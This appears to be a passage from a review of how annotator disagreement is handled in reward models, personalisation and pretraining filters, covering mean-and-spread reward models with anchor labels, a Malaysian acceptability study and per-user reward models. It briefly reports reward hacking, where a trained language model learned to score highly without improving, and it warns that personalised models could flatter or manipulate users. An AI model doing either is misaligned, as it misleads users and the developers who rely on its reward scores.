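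Jury learning is most useful when a decision affects a group that is rare among the annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who argue that the majority of raters can be systematically wrong about a statement when the group it targets is a minority of the raters. But predictions for a group are least reliable when it has few members in the data, and recruiting more of them exposes people to abuse aimed at their own community. HateXplain does not record its annotators' backgrounds, so nobody can test jury learning on it.

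### Reward models with a mean and a spread

Where the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, Fang and colleagues give it two numbers. They assume that the value raters place on an answer follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

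where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Comparisons alone do not determine the means and spreads. If A's mean is 0.36 higher than B's and both spreads are 1, 60% of raters prefer A. If the gap is 3.6 and both spreads are 10, 60% still prefer A. Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, does not change any predicted probability.

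These two changes are fairly harmless in themselves, since neither affects which answer has the higher mean or which divides raters more. A bigger practical problem is that most datasets compare each answer with only one other. A single split cannot determine two means and two spreads, so the model has to estimate them from similar answers to other prompts.

Fang and colleagues therefore add anchor labels, which record whether an answer clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of clearing each bar, then

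$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)} \qquad\qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

With the bars at −1 and 1, if 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures for a second answer are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0 but its spread is 2. Comparing the two answers directly would give a 50/50 split and would not show that people disagree more about the second.

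The method worked on artificial data, where the researchers drew each anchor label from the same distribution the model had to recover. For real answers, they had a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models score each answer once, rather than asking several people about each bar. The top quarter of answers counted as clearing both bars and the bottom quarter as clearing neither. Because each label comes from one scorer, it contains no disagreement between people, so the spread the model learns may partly measure how hard the label is to predict from the text.

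Three of the four training datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, contain human votes. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the ten "raters" are themselves reward models. Fang and colleagues dropped every pair with an exactly even vote, which removes some of the most contested cases. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which each pair has a designated better answer and guessing would score 50%:

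| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Mean and spread, no anchors | Mean and spread, Skywork anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 68.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
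| MultiPref, 8 billion | 69.0% | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 85.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% |

The anchors helped in five of the six rows, but their labels came from a Skywork model that scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, more than any model in the table. None of the other methods had access to those labels. The largest gain is over models that did worse than guessing. Testing whether modelling the spread matters would require training an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same anchor labels.

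Gains were also much smaller on a second test, PPE-P, which uses people's choices between chatbot answers. With Skywork anchors, the model beat the best alternative by 0 to 1.2 percentage points. With labels from the larger DeepSeek model, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 86.1% for that DeepSeek model. This suggests that anchors add something beyond copying the scorer, although the version without anchors had already reached 88.2%.

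The comparison between soft and majority labels is fairer, because the data and the model are otherwise the same. Models trained on soft labels were more accurate in four of the six rows and gave more realistic probabilities in five, as measured by cross-entropy on RewardBench. With majority labels, the smaller model trained on MultiPref was more accurate but badly overconfident. Its cross-entropy was 1.13, far worse than the 0.73 it had with soft labels or the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time.

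Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model and to pick the best of up to 64 answers. In training, answer quality soon fell when the reward model was trained on majority labels or had a spread without anchors, because the language model learned to score highly without improving. The anchored versions remained stable and did best. Picking answers by a low quantile also worked better than picking by the mean. At the 25th percentile, an answer with mean 1.0 and spread 2 scores −0.35, and one with mean 0.8 and spread 0.5 scores 0.46, so the less divisive answer is picked.

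In all these tests, the answers were judged by another reward model that gives each answer one score. The results therefore show that the spread can protect against errors in the reward model, but not that people with minority preferences get better answers. A rule that avoids divisive answers could even give them worse ones. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent raters who split into one group that loves an answer and another that hates it.

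### Asking whether each answer is acceptable

A developer can also change the question it asks raters. Chua and colleagues did this in Malaysia by letting raters accept more than one of three answers (A, B and C) to each prompt. A majority accepted A on 79 of the 107 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt made A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36 and C's 14. The rule for breaking ties may explain part of A's lead, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer and B received the most approvals overall.

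Counting only the answers that everyone accepted gives no better evidence of distinct viewpoints than the earlier majority count. All three people accepted the same two or more answers on 21% of prompts, but independent decisions at the overall acceptance rate of 65% would produce this result on about 18%. The written reasons are more informative. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and office norms. A chatbot could reasonably give either answer or combine them.

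Chua and colleagues present their study as a diagnosis and did not train a reward model. The study had only 20 participants, assigned to prompts at random, so the people most familiar with a regional issue may not have judged it. But the study's question would suit Fang and colleagues' method well. If several people said whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was excellent, the two bars would reflect human disagreement instead of one model's scores.

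### Fitting models to groups or individuals

The methods that keep the most information learn a different reward for each group or person. According to Gârbacea, a developer can store a short list of numbers for each user, train a small add-on to the model's weights, send requests to specialised parts of the model, or put the user's past choices into the prompt. Some personalised reward models add a user-specific part to a shared score, so that the model can learn what counts as a correct answer from everyone's data.

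Gârbacea reports gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing and prediction. LaMP tests tasks where a user's history should help, so gains on other tasks may be smaller. Storage and computing are probably not the main obstacle, since one system can serve thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor.

Learning what a person wants is harder. Someone who has a lasting preference for short answers but follows it in only 80% of comparisons would give the same verdict on a repeated comparison 68% of the time, the rate in the small repeat study described earlier. Five comparisons testing this preference would identify it correctly 94% of the time. Testing ten unrelated preferences this way would take 50 comparisons, with only a 55% chance of getting all ten right. Few users would answer 50 questions before using a chatbot.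 A developer can instead infer preferences from ordinary use, but people may edit or abandon an answer for many reasons unrelated to these preferences.

Gârbacea responds to the objection that preferences are unstable by arguing that instability calls for better models. This is convincing for preferences that change predictably, such as wanting shorter answers when in a hurry, but not for random variation, which no model can predict. Gârbacea also proposes that models should adapt style, format and technical level freely, adapt on value-laden topics only with safeguards, and never adapt factual accuracy or safety to the user. Without such limits, a personalised model could keep telling people what they already believe, or use its knowledge of them to manipulate them.

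### Choosing between averaging and modelling

The case for averaging is strongest when disagreement is mostly error, and the repeated comparisons and mislabelled Skywork-Reward-V2 pairs described earlier suggest that it sometimes is. A model of individual raters may also learn mainly noise if it has only a few dozen labels from each. Averaging also makes sense for a chatbot that cannot tell its users apart, because following the majority pleases the most people.

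Group labels can also stereotype people. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, in which young people split 49% to 48% on whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera, a legal category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Group membership therefore helps to predict opinions, but a system that assumed every young Malay supported the privileges would be wrong about roughly one in four of them.

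The same figures support the case for modelling disagreement, since random error would not vary with region or ethnicity. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which raters' demographic backgrounds influenced their judgements of offensiveness, and their political attitudes influenced what they labelled as sexist. When disagreement depends on raters' backgrounds or attitudes, a majority label reflects the more common view among the annotators, but the model learns it as a fact about the text.

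A developer can usually find out which case applies:

| Observation | Favours averaging | Favours modelling |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters judge the same items again | They contradict themselves about as often as they contradict others | They repeat their own labels |
| A model predicts new labels with and without knowing the rater | Knowing the rater does not help | Knowing the rater improves the predictions |
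| Raters get more time or the relevant facts | The split shrinks | The split remains |
| The finished system meets a user | It cannot tell users apart and must give one answer | It can ask, adapt or offer alternatives |

The prediction test is the easiest to run because it needs only existing labels with rater identities. It should include an intermediate model that gives each rater a single severity score. If that model predicts as well as one with a full set of preferences for each rater, raters differ mainly in how strict they are, and the developer can correct for this without modelling individual tastes. None of these observations would reveal a bias that all the raters share.

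Soft labels are a sensible default when several labels per item already exist. They add no annotation cost, usually make a model's confidence more realistic, and do not require storing personal information. Methods that keep rater identities are worthwhile mainly when differences between raters are stable and the finished system can use them, for example by adapting to a user or sending a contested post to a human moderator.

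### Carrying the methods over to pretraining filters

None of the filters described in earlier sections was trained on disagreement among human raters. Modelling it would be technically simple because a filter already turns each page into a vector. Adding an output head for each rater, or one for the mean rating and one for the spread, would take very little compute compared with producing that vector. Collecting labels would be the main expense. At a dollar per judgement, five judgements on each of 20,000 pages would cost $100,000.

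Knowing the spread of raters' scores could change which pages a filter keeps. Suppose raters score pages from 0 to 5, and the scores for each page roughly follow a normal distribution. One page has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A filter that uses the mean ranks the first page higher. But only 16% of raters would give the first page a 3 or more, compared with 37% for the second. If the second page is a specialist text that experts value and other raters find useless, a developer might well want to keep it.

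Disagreement is in one respect easier to preserve in a corpus than in a chatbot, because a corpus can include pages that different raters value, while a single chatbot answer can't be both direct and cautious. The developer could let each group of raters fill a share of the corpus with the pages it scores highest. This would admit more of each group's mistakes, as happens when a page needs to pass only one of several filters, but it would prevent the largest group from choosing every page.

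Modelling disagreement may not improve filtering, for two reasons. Most filters now learn from a language model's scores, and differences between runs or models would be a poor substitute for differences between people, because the models share so many errors. More fundamentally, agreement with the volunteers in the DCLM experiment did not reliably predict which filter would produce the best model. If people's average judgement of a page is a poor guide to its value for training, their disagreement may be too. A developer could test this by selecting equal amounts of text by mean score and by each group's favourites, then training a small model on each selection. The comparison should include tests on dialect and informal prose as well as the usual benchmarks.
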